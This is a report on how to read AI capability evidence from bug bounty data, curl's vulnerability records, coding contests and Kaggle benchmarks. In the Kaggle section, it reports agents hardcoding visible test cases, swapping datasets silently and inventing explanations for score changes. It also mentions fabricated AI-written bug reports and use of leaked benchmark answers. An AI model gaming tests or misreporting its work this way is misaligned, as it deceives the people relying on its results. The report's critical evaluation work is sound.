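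Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report, so reading them all by hand would have taken roughly 700 to 1,400 hours. Elastic built an AI triage system that costs about $2 per report and leaves the final decision to a person. HackerOne filters the reports first, and the system rejects around 70% of those that remain.

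In tests on 764 past reports, Elastic's system matched the human decision 85% of the time. Agreement can be high without much skill because most reports are bad. On a platform where a quarter of reports are valid, a program that rejected everything would match the human decision 75% of the time. Elastic also measured precision on a smaller sample and found that humans had accepted only 68% of the reports its system would have accepted.

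Systems like this make it harder to compare confirmed rates over time, because the judging changes along with the agents. Elastic's early versions were too strict on reports of cross-site scripting, the flaw that XBOW's agent mostly found. Acceptance rates at Elastic range from below 10% for some kinds of flaw to above 50% for others. An agent can therefore raise its overall rate by reporting more of the kinds that companies tend to accept, without getting better at finding any of them.

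### Programmes that cut or stopped rewards in 2026

Several well-known programmes reduced or ended their payments in 2026 for different reasons, two of which support opposite conclusions about AI capability. News reports often treated the changes as a judgment on AI.

HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that rewards people for finding holes in widely used open-source software, because people were finding holes faster than they could be fixed. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes the company as saying that AI had increased both the "coverage and speed" of research. *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the fund later cut its reward for a critical flaw from $9,250 to $2,257. We would expect this if AI were finding many real holes.

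Google suspended its bounty for open-source software because of bad reports, and said that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*). The curl project had already closed its own bounty. But invalid submissions reflect the people sending them more than the abilities of the best agents. Someone who pastes a chatbot's first guess into a form loses little if it is wrong, while XBOW had employees and a reputation to protect.

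GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, kept paying for bug reports but reserved its highest rewards for hunters with a proven record. It first required working demonstrations and replaced cash with branded gifts for minor findings, according to GitHub's *Raising the bar*. From late July, it paid the public a flat $10,000 for a critical flaw and $250 for a minor one. The old reward for a critical flaw was $20,000 to $30,000, according to the Czech news site Root.cz (Krčmář, in *GitHub snižuje odměny za hlášení chyb*). Proven hunters can join an invitation-only tier that pays at least $30,000 for a critical flaw, according to GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026). Newcomers may send at most four reports until they have built a good record.

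These rules will probably raise GitHub's confirmed rate, because they discourage careless reports and limit how many an unproven account can send. A reader who saw the rate jump after July 2026 might mistake the effect of the rules for an improvement in agents.

Intel's case is the least clear. In September it replaced rewards of up to $100,000 with an unpaid disclosure programme. Garland lists Intel among the companies overwhelmed by AI reports, but Antipov points out that Intel gave no public reason. The change is therefore at least as much evidence about Intel's budget or priorities as about AI.

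### The same work as a benchmark

BountyBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, shows what bounty data would look like if it counted every attempt. It contains 40 real vulnerabilities from 25 open-source systems, and each vulnerability had earned a bounty of between $10 and $30,485. It provides a rebuilt, private copy of each system for agents to attack, with three tasks per vulnerability.

In the Detect task, the agent gets the code, a running copy of the software and any logins it needs, but no hint about what is wrong. It must write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. The scorer runs the exploit on the flawed version and on versions with a known flaw repaired. The exploit passes if it works on the flawed version but fails on a repaired one, because it must then depend on the flaw that the repair fixed. It also passes if it causes certain kinds of damage,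 such as crashing the server.

In the Exploit task, the agent receives a description of the flaw and must produce a working attack. In the Patch task, it must repair the flaw without breaking the software. One successful repair of the Lunary flaw was a few words of code that made the deletion command check that the project belonged to the user's organisation.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents built on models from early 2025, allowing up to three attempts per task. OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model had the best Detect result, 12.5% (five of the 40), and repaired 90% of the vulnerabilities. In the researchers' own simpler harness, o3 detected none and repaired 35%. This is a much larger harness effect than Liu and Han found among mature coding products.

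That 12.5% and XBOW's 49% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that agents do better in the field. If a bank's website has 100 holes and an agent files five reports, four of them correct, its confirmed rate is 80%, but it has found only 4% of the holes. Bounty records show the confirmed rate but cannot show the share of holes found, because nobody knows how many remain. Detect comes closer to measuring that share, although it too leaves out most holes that nobody had reported when the researchers built it.

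The benchmark's dollar values also show that earnings are a noisy measure of capability. Three agents each had two successes on Detect, a score of 5%, but they would have earned $1,025, $1,350 and $2,400. None of the eight agents earned the largest bounty. On a live platform, one lucky find of that size could make a mediocre agent look better than a good one for a year.

Google's 1,072 fixes are a better indication of what agents can do in 2026 than BountyBench's scores or XBOW's record, neither of which describes current agents. However, Google has its own models, its own code and a large security team.

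### Rating

The one advantage of an audited confirmed rate over a benchmark score, as evidence of deployed capability, is that the vulnerabilities are new. Benchmarks are better for comparing agents. Rankings and payout totals are worse than both measures. The most useful question for a company that advertises its bounty record is how many findings its staff discarded before submitting the rest.

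| Field | Ranking | Payout total | Confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signal tracks | Volume of accepted reports, paid or unpaid | Demand for scarce findings, by people and agents together | Deployed capability of the agent and its reviewers |
| Direction of bias | Level too high as a guide to skill; trend unclear, because entrants come and go | Level unclear; trend too flat when companies cut prices for flaws that agents find easily | Level too high, because staff remove bad reports first; trend unclear when rules or judges change |
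| Delay | About three months | Up to a year or more | Weeks to months |
| Ease of gaming | Cheap: file many simple reports with unpaid programmes | Expensive: companies are spending their own money | Cheap: submit only the safest findings |

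## Following vulnerability reports to one software project

A bounty platform's confirmed rate can change with the share of reports each programme receives, even when the agents and judges stay the same. Suppose a strict programme accepts 10% of reports and a lenient one accepts 50%. If each receives 100 reports, the platform's rate is 30%. If the strict programme then receives 300 and the lenient one still receives 100, the rate falls to 20%.

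Following one project with the same judges avoids this problem. The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer tool that runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, explains how the project handles security reports in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). In 2025, seven experienced maintainers decided whether each report described a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or neither. They rate vulnerabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and each published one gets a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws. The project also aims to publish the reports it rejects, so outsiders can count the failures that payout totals leave out.

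curl is an unusually hard target. Its programmers have written and rewritten the average line about four times, and automated tools search the code constantly. An agent that finds little there may find a great deal in a bank's payment program that nobody has examined closely. The curl record is therefore a better guide to whether agents are improving than to how many flaws they would find elsewhere.

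### The record from 2024 to November 2026

*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a conference talk by Stenberg about curl. Before AI-written reports became common, he said, about one report in six described a real vulnerability. In 2025 it was one in 20 or 30. One report from May 2025 claimed a new attack, but it included output from a fake debugging session and named a function that did not exist in curl. The project was paying between $500 for a minor flaw and $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg complained that every report claimed to be critical.

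On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying for security reports and moved them from HackerOne to GitHub. The flood of reports then "dried out substantially", according to Stenberg's blog, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. But GitHub had no way to publish rejected reports, among other shortcomings, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying.

By late April the confirmed rate was back to 15 or 16%, with about twice as many reports as in 2025, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). In May the project was getting more than one report a day. In July the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports to get some rest. In October they received about ten a day for several days, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* for October 24, 2026.

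The number of real vulnerabilities reported to curl rose much faster than the share of reports that were confirmed, because the number of reports also grew. If 4% of reports were right in 2025, 100 reports contained four vulnerabilities. At the April pace, curl would have received 200 reports in the same time, containing about 31 vulnerabilities. The yearly totals rose similarly. Stenberg writes that curl published nine vulnerabilities in 2025 and had confirmed 81 in 2026 by mid-November.

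Few of the flaws were serious. The project published nine in curl itself on 2 September, and its public list, *CVEs*, rates eight as low severity and one as medium.

### Did the agents improve?

The obvious explanation for the rise in curl's confirmed rate from 4% to 15.5% is that agents got better at finding vulnerabilities. Curl also removed the reward, which may have raised the rate by driving away careless reporters. But losing bad reports can't explain the rise by itself, because the total number of reports would have had to fall by about three-quarters, and it doubled.

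Ending the bounty may have helped to get rid of the fabricated reports, but it can't fully explain the change. One person at Stenberg's talk belonged to a project that had never paid for reports and had still seen a 600% increase in bad ones. Good AI-assisted findings also arrived while curl was still paying. According to Stenberg's newsletter for December 13, 2025, AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

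The change of platform is a weaker explanation. Reports went to HackerOne both in 2025 and in April 2026, so the platform cannot explain the difference between those two periods. The change may explain some of the lull in February.

When Stenberg asked about the change on Mastodon, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had noticed it too. This informal poll is weak evidence of how widespread the change was, because people who had noticed nothing had less reason to answer. But curl's decision to stop paying for reports is very unlikely to explain why the reports that Linux received also improved.

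It is much harder to separate better models from better tools built around them. Stenberg wrote at the end of 2025 that scanners from two security companies, AISLE and ZeroPath, had already led to several hundred bug fixes, in a year when most reports to curl were worthless. So some people could get good results from AI well before the confirmed rate recovered. Ordinary reporters seem to have begun getting them too in spring 2026. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that by October, all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI.

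Reporters rarely say which model they used. Newer tools also often build a working demonstration of the flaw, so a careful reporter can discard false findings before sending anything. This filtering raises the share of reports that are confirmed, even if the underlying model is no better at spotting flaws. It still counts as an improvement in deployed capability, because the harness is part of the agent. Measuring how much the models alone improved requires a controlled test.

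More searching probably explains part of the rise in real findings, because people who point an agent at curl and find nothing don't report it. But more searching alone would not explain why a larger share of the reports were correct. Most likely, the agents available to ordinary researchers improved a great deal between 2025 and spring 2026, and more people used them.

### Several scanners, one program

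In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws, but gave selected organisations early access. Somebody with access scanned curl for the project. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) describes the result, which arrived on 6 May. Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the maintainers accepted one, of low severity.

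On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security, OpenAI's code scanner, showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own scanner and sent 29 reports, six of which became published vulnerabilities within days. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Fort (2026) presents this as a six-to-zero win for AISLE, which published the article.

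On 5 November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects, sent curl a much longer list, with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' verdict on each one.

| System and month in 2026 | Reported | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mythos, August | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
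| Codex Security, August | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 | 22 | 1 |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

AISLE itself classified its findings as ordinary bugs or, in one case, a false alarm. The table leaves out about 20 findings that Mythos itself labelled as ordinary bugs in May, and 23 findings from OSS Scanner.

The August comparison was less even than Fort's headline suggests, because Mythos and Codex Security had both examined curl before and the maintainers had been fixing what they found. The two zeros therefore reflect only what was left for those tools to find, not everything they could find. By May, AI scanners, including Codex Security, had prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes. In June, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and produced 22 issues. As of Stenberg's June 12, 2026 newsletter, the maintainers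 had accepted one as a vulnerability.

Even so, AISLE clearly found flaws that Mythos had missed. According to curl's own list, all six had been in the code since 2025 or earlier, so they were there for Mythos to find in both May and August. *AISLE Discovers 6 New CVEs in curl* (AISLE, 2026) reports that the company had also led other security companies in June, with six of the 18 vulnerabilities in that month's release. The company concludes that a well-built system around a model matters more than having the most powerful model.

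That conclusion is plausible, but these results can't isolate the effect of the harness. Nobody has published how many runs each system made or what they cost. Fort calls AISLE's system autonomous, while Stenberg credits "a team of skilled humans" behind it and says several AISLE engineers spent a lot of time on curl. AISLE may have won through better software, more computing, more human effort or a combination.

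### An empty result is weak evidence of safety

On 15 September, three weeks after Mythos found nothing, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw found with OSS Scanner. The flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. An attack needed an unlikely combination of conditions to succeed, but the maintainers rated the flaw high severity, the first in curl to get that rating since October 2023. They brought the next release forward by two weeks to fix it.

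The flaw was in versions of curl already in use, so it was almost certainly in the code that Mythos and AISLE examined in late August, but neither system reported it. AISLE's August scan was also far from complete, since its next audit led to another 18 published vulnerabilities in October.

An invented example shows why empty results are so common. Suppose 20 vulnerabilities remain in a program, and a scanner has a 5% chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, the scanner will find nothing 36% of the time (0.95^20). Running it again would improve the odds of finding one, unless the scanner can't detect any of the 20.

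A scanner's empty result means much more if somebody has measured how often the scanner finds known flaws. One way to measure this is to run it on an old version of the program and count how many it finds of the vulnerabilities that people later discovered. The test works best with flaws published after the model's training data ends.

### Real bugs with exaggerated labels

Of OSS Scanner's 45 findings, 11% were confirmed as vulnerabilities, compared with 15 or 16% of reports in April. But 41 of the 45, or 91%, identified a real problem of some kind. Among ordinary reports earlier in 2026, about 43% described bugs that were not vulnerabilities. Adding the 15 or 16% that were vulnerabilities, just under 60% identified a real problem. OSS Scanner was therefore better than the typical reporter at finding faults, but worse at distinguishing vulnerabilities from other bugs.

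The likely reason for the exaggeration is that the code alone often doesn't show whether a bug is a vulnerability. That also depends on how people use the software and what its makers have promised. The three false alarms in Mythos's May report, for example, described shortcomings that curl's documentation already disclosed. Other AI-written reports depend on combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. A bounty hunter might have called every flaw critical for money, but money can't explain the exaggeration here, because curl no longer pays bounties and Anthropic runs the scanner as a free service. Stenberg notes that human reporters are bad at judging severity too.

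One of OSS Scanner's findings had the problem backwards, and the proposed fix would have created the vulnerability that the finding described.

Wrong labels waste time because the maintainers have to investigate every claim. Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes them hours or even days. The slides also quote an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers check them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan.

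### The maintainers moved the line

The confirmed rate also depends on what the maintainers count as a vulnerability, and in autumn 2026 they became stricter. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced plans to decline more reports of flaws that don't hurt real users. The maintainers' control is limited, because a reporter can appeal under the rules of the CVE catalogue, and another organisation may then list the flaw anyway.

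With only 45 findings, a small change in how strictly the maintainers define a vulnerability can change the confirmed rate a lot. If they had accepted just two of the 36 ordinary bugs as minor vulnerabilities, OSS Scanner's rate would have risen from 11% to 16%, about the same as in April. Its lower rate is therefore no evidence that agents got worse between April and November. The share of reports that identify any real problem is steadier, because it doesn't depend on how the maintainers separate vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs.

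A second rule change will distort HackerOne's figures. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to file low- and medium-severity reports publicly on GitHub. If someone sends one to HackerOne instead, the maintainers ask them to resubmit it and close the original as "informative", a label that normally counts as a rejection. More than 90% of curl's submissions in recent years were below high severity, so the confirmed rate based on HackerOne's labels would fall sharply even if every report were correct.

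### Firefox and OpenSSL

Stenberg's slides list 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox in spring 2026, and 127 in Chrome, up from 30. Both figures fit what people from the Firefox project and others reported on Mastodon, and they support the claim that the surge in real findings extended beyond curl. But they don't show the agents' success rate, because neither comes with the number of reports the browser makers rejected or the number of flaws people found without AI.

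OpenSSL, an encryption library that many programs use, provides a different kind of evidence because it credits whoever finds each vulnerability. The company AISLE found all 12 of the vulnerabilities in OpenSSL's January 2026 release, according to The Next Web. In curl, AISLE found six of 18 vulnerabilities in June, six of ten in September and, by its own count, 18 of 24 in October. These results are strong evidence that AISLE's system and staff, working together, can repeatedly find new flaws in two mature projects. The rising share in curl is harder to interpret, because it would also rise if other people stopped looking.

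### How to build such a record

Anyone can build a similar record from public data, but only for a project that publishes the reports it rejects. Since late October, curl has labelled reports on GitHub as awaiting assessment, not a vulnerability, low severity or medium severity, which makes them easier to count.

1. Make one row for each report, with the date it arrived, the reporter, any tool named, the severity claimed and the severity the maintainers settled on. The arrival date matters because curl holds back formal publication until its next release, often weeks later.
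2. Sort the outcomes into vulnerability, ordinary bug, neither, duplicate and undecided. Give the confirmed rate with and without duplicates, since several people may run the same tool and find the same flaw.
3. Keep scans that the project asked for apart from reports that strangers sent in. OSS Scanner's 45 findings arrived in one email, and could swamp the rest of that month's data.
4. Mark every change in the rules. For curl in 2026, these include the end of payments on 1 February, the return to HackerOne on 1 March, the closure in July and the move of minor reports to GitHub on 26 October.
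5. Have an experienced judge grade a sample of old reports by the current standard, without seeing the original verdicts. If only 30 of 40 old vulnerabilities would still qualify, multiply the old confirmed rate by 0.75 before comparing it with the new one. A sample of rejected reports can show whether the judge would also accept some that the project turned down.
6. Calculate the rate by quarter, not by week, and leave a quarter open until the maintainers have decided nearly all its reports. In one April week curl received seven reports and confirmed one, so a single different decision would have doubled the rate or cut it to zero.

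### Rating

Curl's confirmed rate is a better guide than a platform total to whether the agents people use are improving. As with bug bounties, the flaws are new, which is an advantage over most benchmarks. A benchmark is still better for comparing two agents, because each scanner that examined curl worked on code that earlier scanners had helped to clean up.

| Field | Confirmed rate at one project | Number of vulnerabilities published |
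|---|---|---|
| What the signal tracks | Deployed capability of agents and the people who use them | Capability and adoption together |
| Direction of bias | Level unclear as a guide to other software, because reporters filter their findings but curl is a hard target; trend too flat when easy flaws run out or judges get stricter | Level too low, because many flaws remain unfound; trend too steep when more people are searching |
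| Delay | Days to weeks | Weeks to months |
| Ease of gaming | Moderately hard: maintainers check every claim, but a company can send only its safest findings | Moderately cheap: look for many minor flaws, then advertise the total |

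## Reading programming contest and Kaggle results

The entrants in a contest all get the same task at the same time, unlike the scanners that were run on curl's code one after another. The task is also new, so no model can have memorised the solution. The human opponents have trained for years and want to win, so they are a tougher comparison than a benchmark's pass mark.

Human teams and AI systems have the same time limit but different resources. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer, while an AI company can run many copies of a model on all the problems at once.

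### Exact answers and open-ended scores

In an exact algorithm contest, every problem has a right answer, and entrants write a program that must find it quickly enough on hidden tests. The ICPC gives credit only for programs that pass every test. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils, divides each problem into subtasks, so a slow or incomplete program can still earn some of the problem's 100 points.

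Heuristic contests set problems whose best possible answer is out of reach, and entrants spend from four hours to two weeks improving their scores. In one from December 2025, entrants planned production for an imaginary factory with machines that made apples and machines that built those machines, deciding what to upgrade and in what order.

Once a system gets a perfect score in an exact contest, a better system can only tie it. Heuristic contests rarely have that limit, but their score differences are hard to interpret. A 10% lead might come from one small trick or from days of extra work.

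AtCoder, a Japanese site that runs both types, guards against programs that do well only on the tests used during the contest. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, the ranking shown during that event was provisional, and AtCoder decided the final order by running each entrant's last valid submission on new inputs.

### The main results of 2025 and 2026

| Contest | AI result | Best human result | System | Computing power | Sponsor and form of entry |
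|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | 1.65 trillion points (OpenAI) | 1.81 trillion points | Undisclosed custom model | Undisclosed | OpenAI; live exhibition |
| ICPC finals, 2025 | 12 of 12 problems (OpenAI) | 11 of 12 | GPT-5, which was public, and an experimental model | Undisclosed | Sponsor not reported; run alongside, with an official judge |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | First place (OpenAI) | Second place | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | OpenAI; live exhibition |
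| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | 5 of 5 problems, 8,300 points (OpenAI) | 4,300 points | Model comparable to GPT-5.6, which was about to go on sale | Undisclosed | OpenAI; live exhibition |
| IOI, 2026 | 535.4 of 600 points (NVIDIA) | 498.27 points | Specialised model, with a public release planned | Up to 760 data-centre chips | Sponsor not reported; run alongside, unsupervised |

Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won the 2025 AtCoder Heuristics World Finals, beating OpenAI's system by about 9.5%, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025). The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the system worked for ten hours without help. heise's *AI loses in coding duel* describes it as a specially adapted model, so the result showed little about what OpenAI's customers could do at the time.

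A year later the organisers chose a heuristic problem meant to favour humans, but OpenAI won. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). OpenAI then won the algorithm final against 12 of the world's best programmers. Two of the five problems were not solved by any of the humans.

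The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the winning system still had not solved two problems after two hours. An OpenAI researcher said during the event that the two problems were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen, and that the company could not have solved most of the set six months earlier.

OpenAI's sponsorship is a reason for caution, but automatic tests decided the rankings. AtCoder also advertised the match as part of the contest, so OpenAI could not have hidden a defeat, and in 2025 it did lose. When organizers name the entrants beforehand, the public also learns about failures, which are missing from most company announcements.

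OpenAI competed outside the official rankings at the ICPC, but a contest judge assessed its answers alongside the students'. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that GPT-5 solved 11 problems. An experimental model chose which answers to submit and solved the last problem itself, on the ninth submission. GPT-5, which was publicly available, therefore did most of the solving, but customers could not buy the whole system.

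NVIDIA's IOI result is by far the best documented, but also the least supervised. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes how the company ran its system during the contest, before the problems were public, under the human contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. But the IOI did not oversee the run, and a poor result would not have appeared in any official ranking.

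The student Xu Qiwen came first among nearly 400 participants, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). NVIDIA's system beat Xu's score by 37 points. The company later ran a more general version of the system five times on the same problems. Its scores averaged 521.7 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one run fell just short of Xu's score.

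### How much of the score came from repeated attempts

NVIDIA's system generated 200 programs per problem in each of its first four rounds and 1,000 in the fifth. It submitted ten programs per round and used the scores from each round to guide the next. In total, it chose its 50 submissions per problem from 1,800 programs. Student contestants were also allowed 50 submissions per problem, but none could write 1,800 programs in five hours.

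The general version of NVIDIA's large model scored about 304 points on the 2025 problems with a single attempt and 502 after five rounds. A gold medal required 438.3. The best of the ten models that Ficek and colleagues compared scored about 396 with one attempt. Someone who asks a model once should therefore expect results closer to the single-attempt scores.

Researchers who use past problems can also drop the submission limit. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) estimated the highest scores four freely downloadable models could get if each generated up to 5,000 programs per subtask. Only one could reach gold level.

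The apple-machine contest gives a better idea of what a small company could buy. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, entered its ALE-Agent live with AtCoder's special permission, and the agent beat all 804 human participants. It made 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview during the four-hour run, which cost about $1,300. Both models were available to customers, but the harness was Sakana's own.

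Sakana's agent had entered many earlier contests under the same account, so its failures are public too. In May 2025 it came 21st out of 1,000, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. The December win was its first. Its results to that point corresponded to 66th place among active users, which is a fairer measure of its usual ability than first place.

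Contest results are better evidence that AI systems are improving than of how fast they are improving. OpenAI's entry in the International Olympiad in Informatics was in the 49th percentile in 2024, and in 2025 it outscored all but five of 330 contestants. In 2026 NVIDIA's entry outscored every contestant. The problems were new each year, so memorised answers cannot explain the rise. But the systems and probably their budgets also changed, and nobody has separated the effect of better models from that of more computing.

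### Kaggle's two leaderboards

Entrants in Kaggle contests make predictions from data, such as which customers will leave a phone company. They typically receive a training set with the answers and a test set without them. Kaggle scores their predictions on one part of the test set during the contest and shows the results on a public leaderboard. Scores on the rest stay hidden until the contest ends and decide the final ranking.

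The test set has a hidden part because repeated submissions can overfit the public leaderboard, which means fitting its accidental features instead of patterns that hold for new data. Suppose an agent submits 100 models that are all 80% accurate, and the public part contains 1,000 cases. Chance moves each public score by about 1.3 percentage points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000). If the models' errors are independent, the best public score will be around 83%, but that model will still get about 80% on the hidden part.

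A hidden test set can also become less reliable if people keep using it. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organisers of ARC Prize, a reasoning contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Each score reveals a little about the answers. An ordinary Kaggle contest avoids this by revealing the hidden scores only once.

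Agents can overfit without seeing any leaderboard. DrivenData, a company that runs similar contests, gave two public coding agents 24 hours each on three of its past contests. Clark reports in *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions* that in a contest to score children's speech recordings, the entry Claude Code chose as its best would have come 33rd out of 37, while an earlier version of the entry would have come 19th. In another contest, Claude Code planned to check its model on five splits of the data but used only one.

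Kaggle awards medals by rank, and the threshold depends on the number of teams. According to *When Agents Train Algorithms*, a team wins a medal if it finishes in the top 40% of a contest with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 places with 250 to 999 teams, or the top 10% with 1,000 or more. Coming 90th therefore earns a medal among 900 teams but not among 200. Some contests, including many for practice, award no medals.

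### Agents in live Kaggle contests

In the clearest live test of an agent working alone, Li, Sun and colleagues (*CoMind*, 2025) entered an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini in eight contests that were still running. On average, it ranked ahead of 92.6% of entrants. Its best result by percentile was 4th of 1,966, and its worst was 22nd of 167.

All eight of the agent's positions in live contests were high enough for a medal under Kaggle's formula, but the same agent reached medal level in only 36% of 75 past contests. One likely reason for the gap is that the live contests had not finished, so other teams could still overtake the agent. The researchers also chose which contests to enter.

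CoMind's agent could read code that other entrants had shared, as human entrants do. It beat the best shared code in five of the eight contests. In the other three, someone who copied that code would have done at least as well.

The best-documented Kaggle successes of 2026 came from people directing agents. *I Stopped Coding for 11 Weeks*, by a programmer who writes as darragh (2026), describes how a two-person team came third out of 3,000 in a January-to-March contest to translate ancient Akkadian tablets. Darragh used Claude Code for all the programming, but chose the data, set the quality standards and decided what to try next. Darragh wrote that the agent sped up the work, but credited the decisions with making the team competitive.

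In March, an NVIDIA employee won one of Kaggle's practice contests with code written by AI models from three companies. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* says the models wrote over 600,000 lines and ran 850 experiments. The employee guided them through a workflow that expert competitors had already developed. The final entry combined 150 of the resulting prediction models.

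People also had to catch the agents' serious mistakes. In Lukyanenko's *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, agents wrote almost all the code for a team that came 93rd out of more than 6,000. Claude repeatedly tried to write the three visible test cases into the program, although Kaggle would replace them with hidden ones. Agents also swapped datasets without saying so and invented explanations for changes in the score. An agent without an experienced supervisor would probably have finished much lower.

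According to NVIDIA's announcement, the company has released a free plugin that lets an agent research a Kaggle contest, reproduce other people's code and submit an entry. Such tools make full automation easy to attempt, which will increase the number of agent entries whether or not the agents improve. The number of medals agents win should therefore be read alongside the number of entries they submit.

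### What the rules allow

Rules on AI differ between Kaggle contests. ARC Prize cuts off internet access while Kaggle evaluates an entry, so the entry cannot call a commercial model such as GPT or Claude. The rule doesn't stop entrants from using such a model to help write the entry beforehand. The *Code of Conduct & Rules* for ML Marathon, a 2026 university contest hosted on Kaggle, describes coding agents as "allowed and expected". Clark says some contests forbid entrants from sharing sensitive data with outside companies, which rules out the strongest models.

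A good rank under ARC Prize's rules is better evidence about models that people can run themselves than about the best commercial agents. In the university contest, a rank measures a student and an agent together.

Some organisers now run separate competitions for AI. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) held one in August 2026, in which AI systems had to solve six tasks over two days. IOAI's *AI Model Track* allows no human involvement after the start, but each organisation uses its own hardware. Kaggle seems to be moving in a similar direction. Ishihara's *Agent 時代の Kaggle 展望* (2026) quotes Kaggle's Meg Risdal as calling for "competitions, but for models and agents".

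Ishihara also expects companies to stop using Kaggle for problems they can set up in-house. If they do, the remaining contests will be harder or stranger, and agents' ranks could fall even as the agents improve.

### Scores on contests that have already ended

Most published figures on agents' Kaggle performance come from past contests. OpenAI built the main benchmark, MLE-bench, from 75 of them. *MLE-bench* recommends giving an agent 24 hours and one mid-range graphics chip, and running it at least three times. The headline score is the share of contests in which the agent's entry would have earned at least a bronze medal. The best agent scored 16.9% when OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. By February 2026, the two best systems with no declared use of leaked answers scored 61.3%.

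A system called Disarray scored 77.8%, but its developers declared that it used leaked answers. The maintainers list four contests whose files reveal answers. In one, entrants predict whether strangers will grant a request for free pizza, and a field in the data shows who gave the pizza. The four contests are worth at most 5.3 points out of 100, so these leaks could account for up to about a third of Disarray's 16-point lead. Disarray also combined four models, which may have helped, and there may be unlisted leaks. The maintainers have put off fixing the known leaks to avoid invalidating earlier results.

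An MLE-bench medal is not equivalent to a Kaggle medal. Kaggle does not release its hidden answers, so MLE-bench splits the old training data into new training and test sets. The agent is therefore scored on different test data from the people it is compared with. Some of the contests date from 2013, so a 2026 agent benefits from more than a decade of better methods. MLE-bench also includes medals for contests where Kaggle gave none.

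Small samples make medal rates noisy. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports medals in 85.7% of contests, which is six out of seven, with one run each. One different result would have moved the score by 14 points. *Praxist* (2026) covers all 75 contests but also uses only one run per system.

In *MLE-World* (2026), one contest with 50 teams accounted for 17 of the 31 gold medals across 17 tasks. One method beat another by 9.8 points on gold medals but trailed it by 4.4 points on the average share of entrants beaten. That share is usually the better figure to quote because it doesn't jump when an entry moves up one place.

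Even the share of entrants an agent beats depends on who entered. DrivenData's two agents would have placed between the 87th and 96th percentiles in its two practice contests. In the prize contest for speech recordings, they would have placed at the 13th and 51st percentiles. The type of data may explain part of the difference, but practice contests also attract beginners and people who try once and leave.

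Older software can beat many of those people too. In *AgentGA* (2026), AutoGluon, which automates model-building without a language model, beat an average of 57.9% of human entrants across 16 contests. AIDE, an earlier language-model agent, beat 57.6%, and the paper's own agent, AgentGA, beat 71.1%. An agent that ranks above half the field has therefore not necessarily done anything that older software couldn't.

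### Agent K and the "grandmaster" claim

In 2024, researchers at Huawei made the controversial claim that their Agent K had reached the level of a Kaggle Grandmaster, the site's highest title. *Large Language Models Orchestrating Structured Reasoning Achieve Kaggle Grandmaster Level* credits the agent with six gold, three silver and seven bronze medals under Kaggle's system. The researchers calculated these medals; the agent did not win them in live competition.

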